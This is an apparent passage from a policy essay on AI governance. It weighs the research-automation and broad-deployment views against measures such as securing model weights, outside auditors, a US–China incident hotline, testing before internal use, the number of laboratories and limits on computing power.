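Securing model weights is useful on either view. It keeps thieves from stealing a self-improving system and criminals from running an ordinary model with its safeguards removed. Embedded evaluators can measure how fast research is going and can also discover that a filter against bioweapons is switched off. Six companies have told the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reports. Whether this helps will depend on what the auditors can see and publish, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

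Communication with China makes sense under both views too. Amodei welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would be valuable both after an accident with a deployed product and during an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed in their debate that the United States should stop antagonising China if it is likely to need a global treaty. Doing so is harder to combine with export controls on chips, which Amodei wants to keep.

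Rules on product releases can work against research-first priorities. If a government requires months of tests before a company releases a model but none before the company's researchers use it, the company has a reason to keep the model internal for longer. The public would then learn less about what AI can do at the stage when the research-first side most wants outsiders to know. Requiring the tests before internal use as well would remove that reason.

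The two sides also disagree about how many developers there should be. Those who expect research automation to drive AI's effects prefer a few closely guarded laboratories, because these are easier to inspect and fewer people can leak their secrets. Narayanan and Kapoor would see this arrangement as fragile and as a way for a few companies to gain too much power.

The hardest conflict to resolve is over limits on computing power. A limit on chips would slow experiments, training and the reinvestment of revenue together, and inspectors can count chips, so it is probably the most dependable way to slow AI development if research automation comes first. If broad deployment comes first, however, those chips will run the new workforce, and limiting them would hold back AI nurses and bookkeepers along with AI researchers. A government could try to limit only the computing that laboratories use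 for research, but a laboratory can switch a chip from serving customers to running experiments within minutes, so someone would have to check from inside the laboratory.
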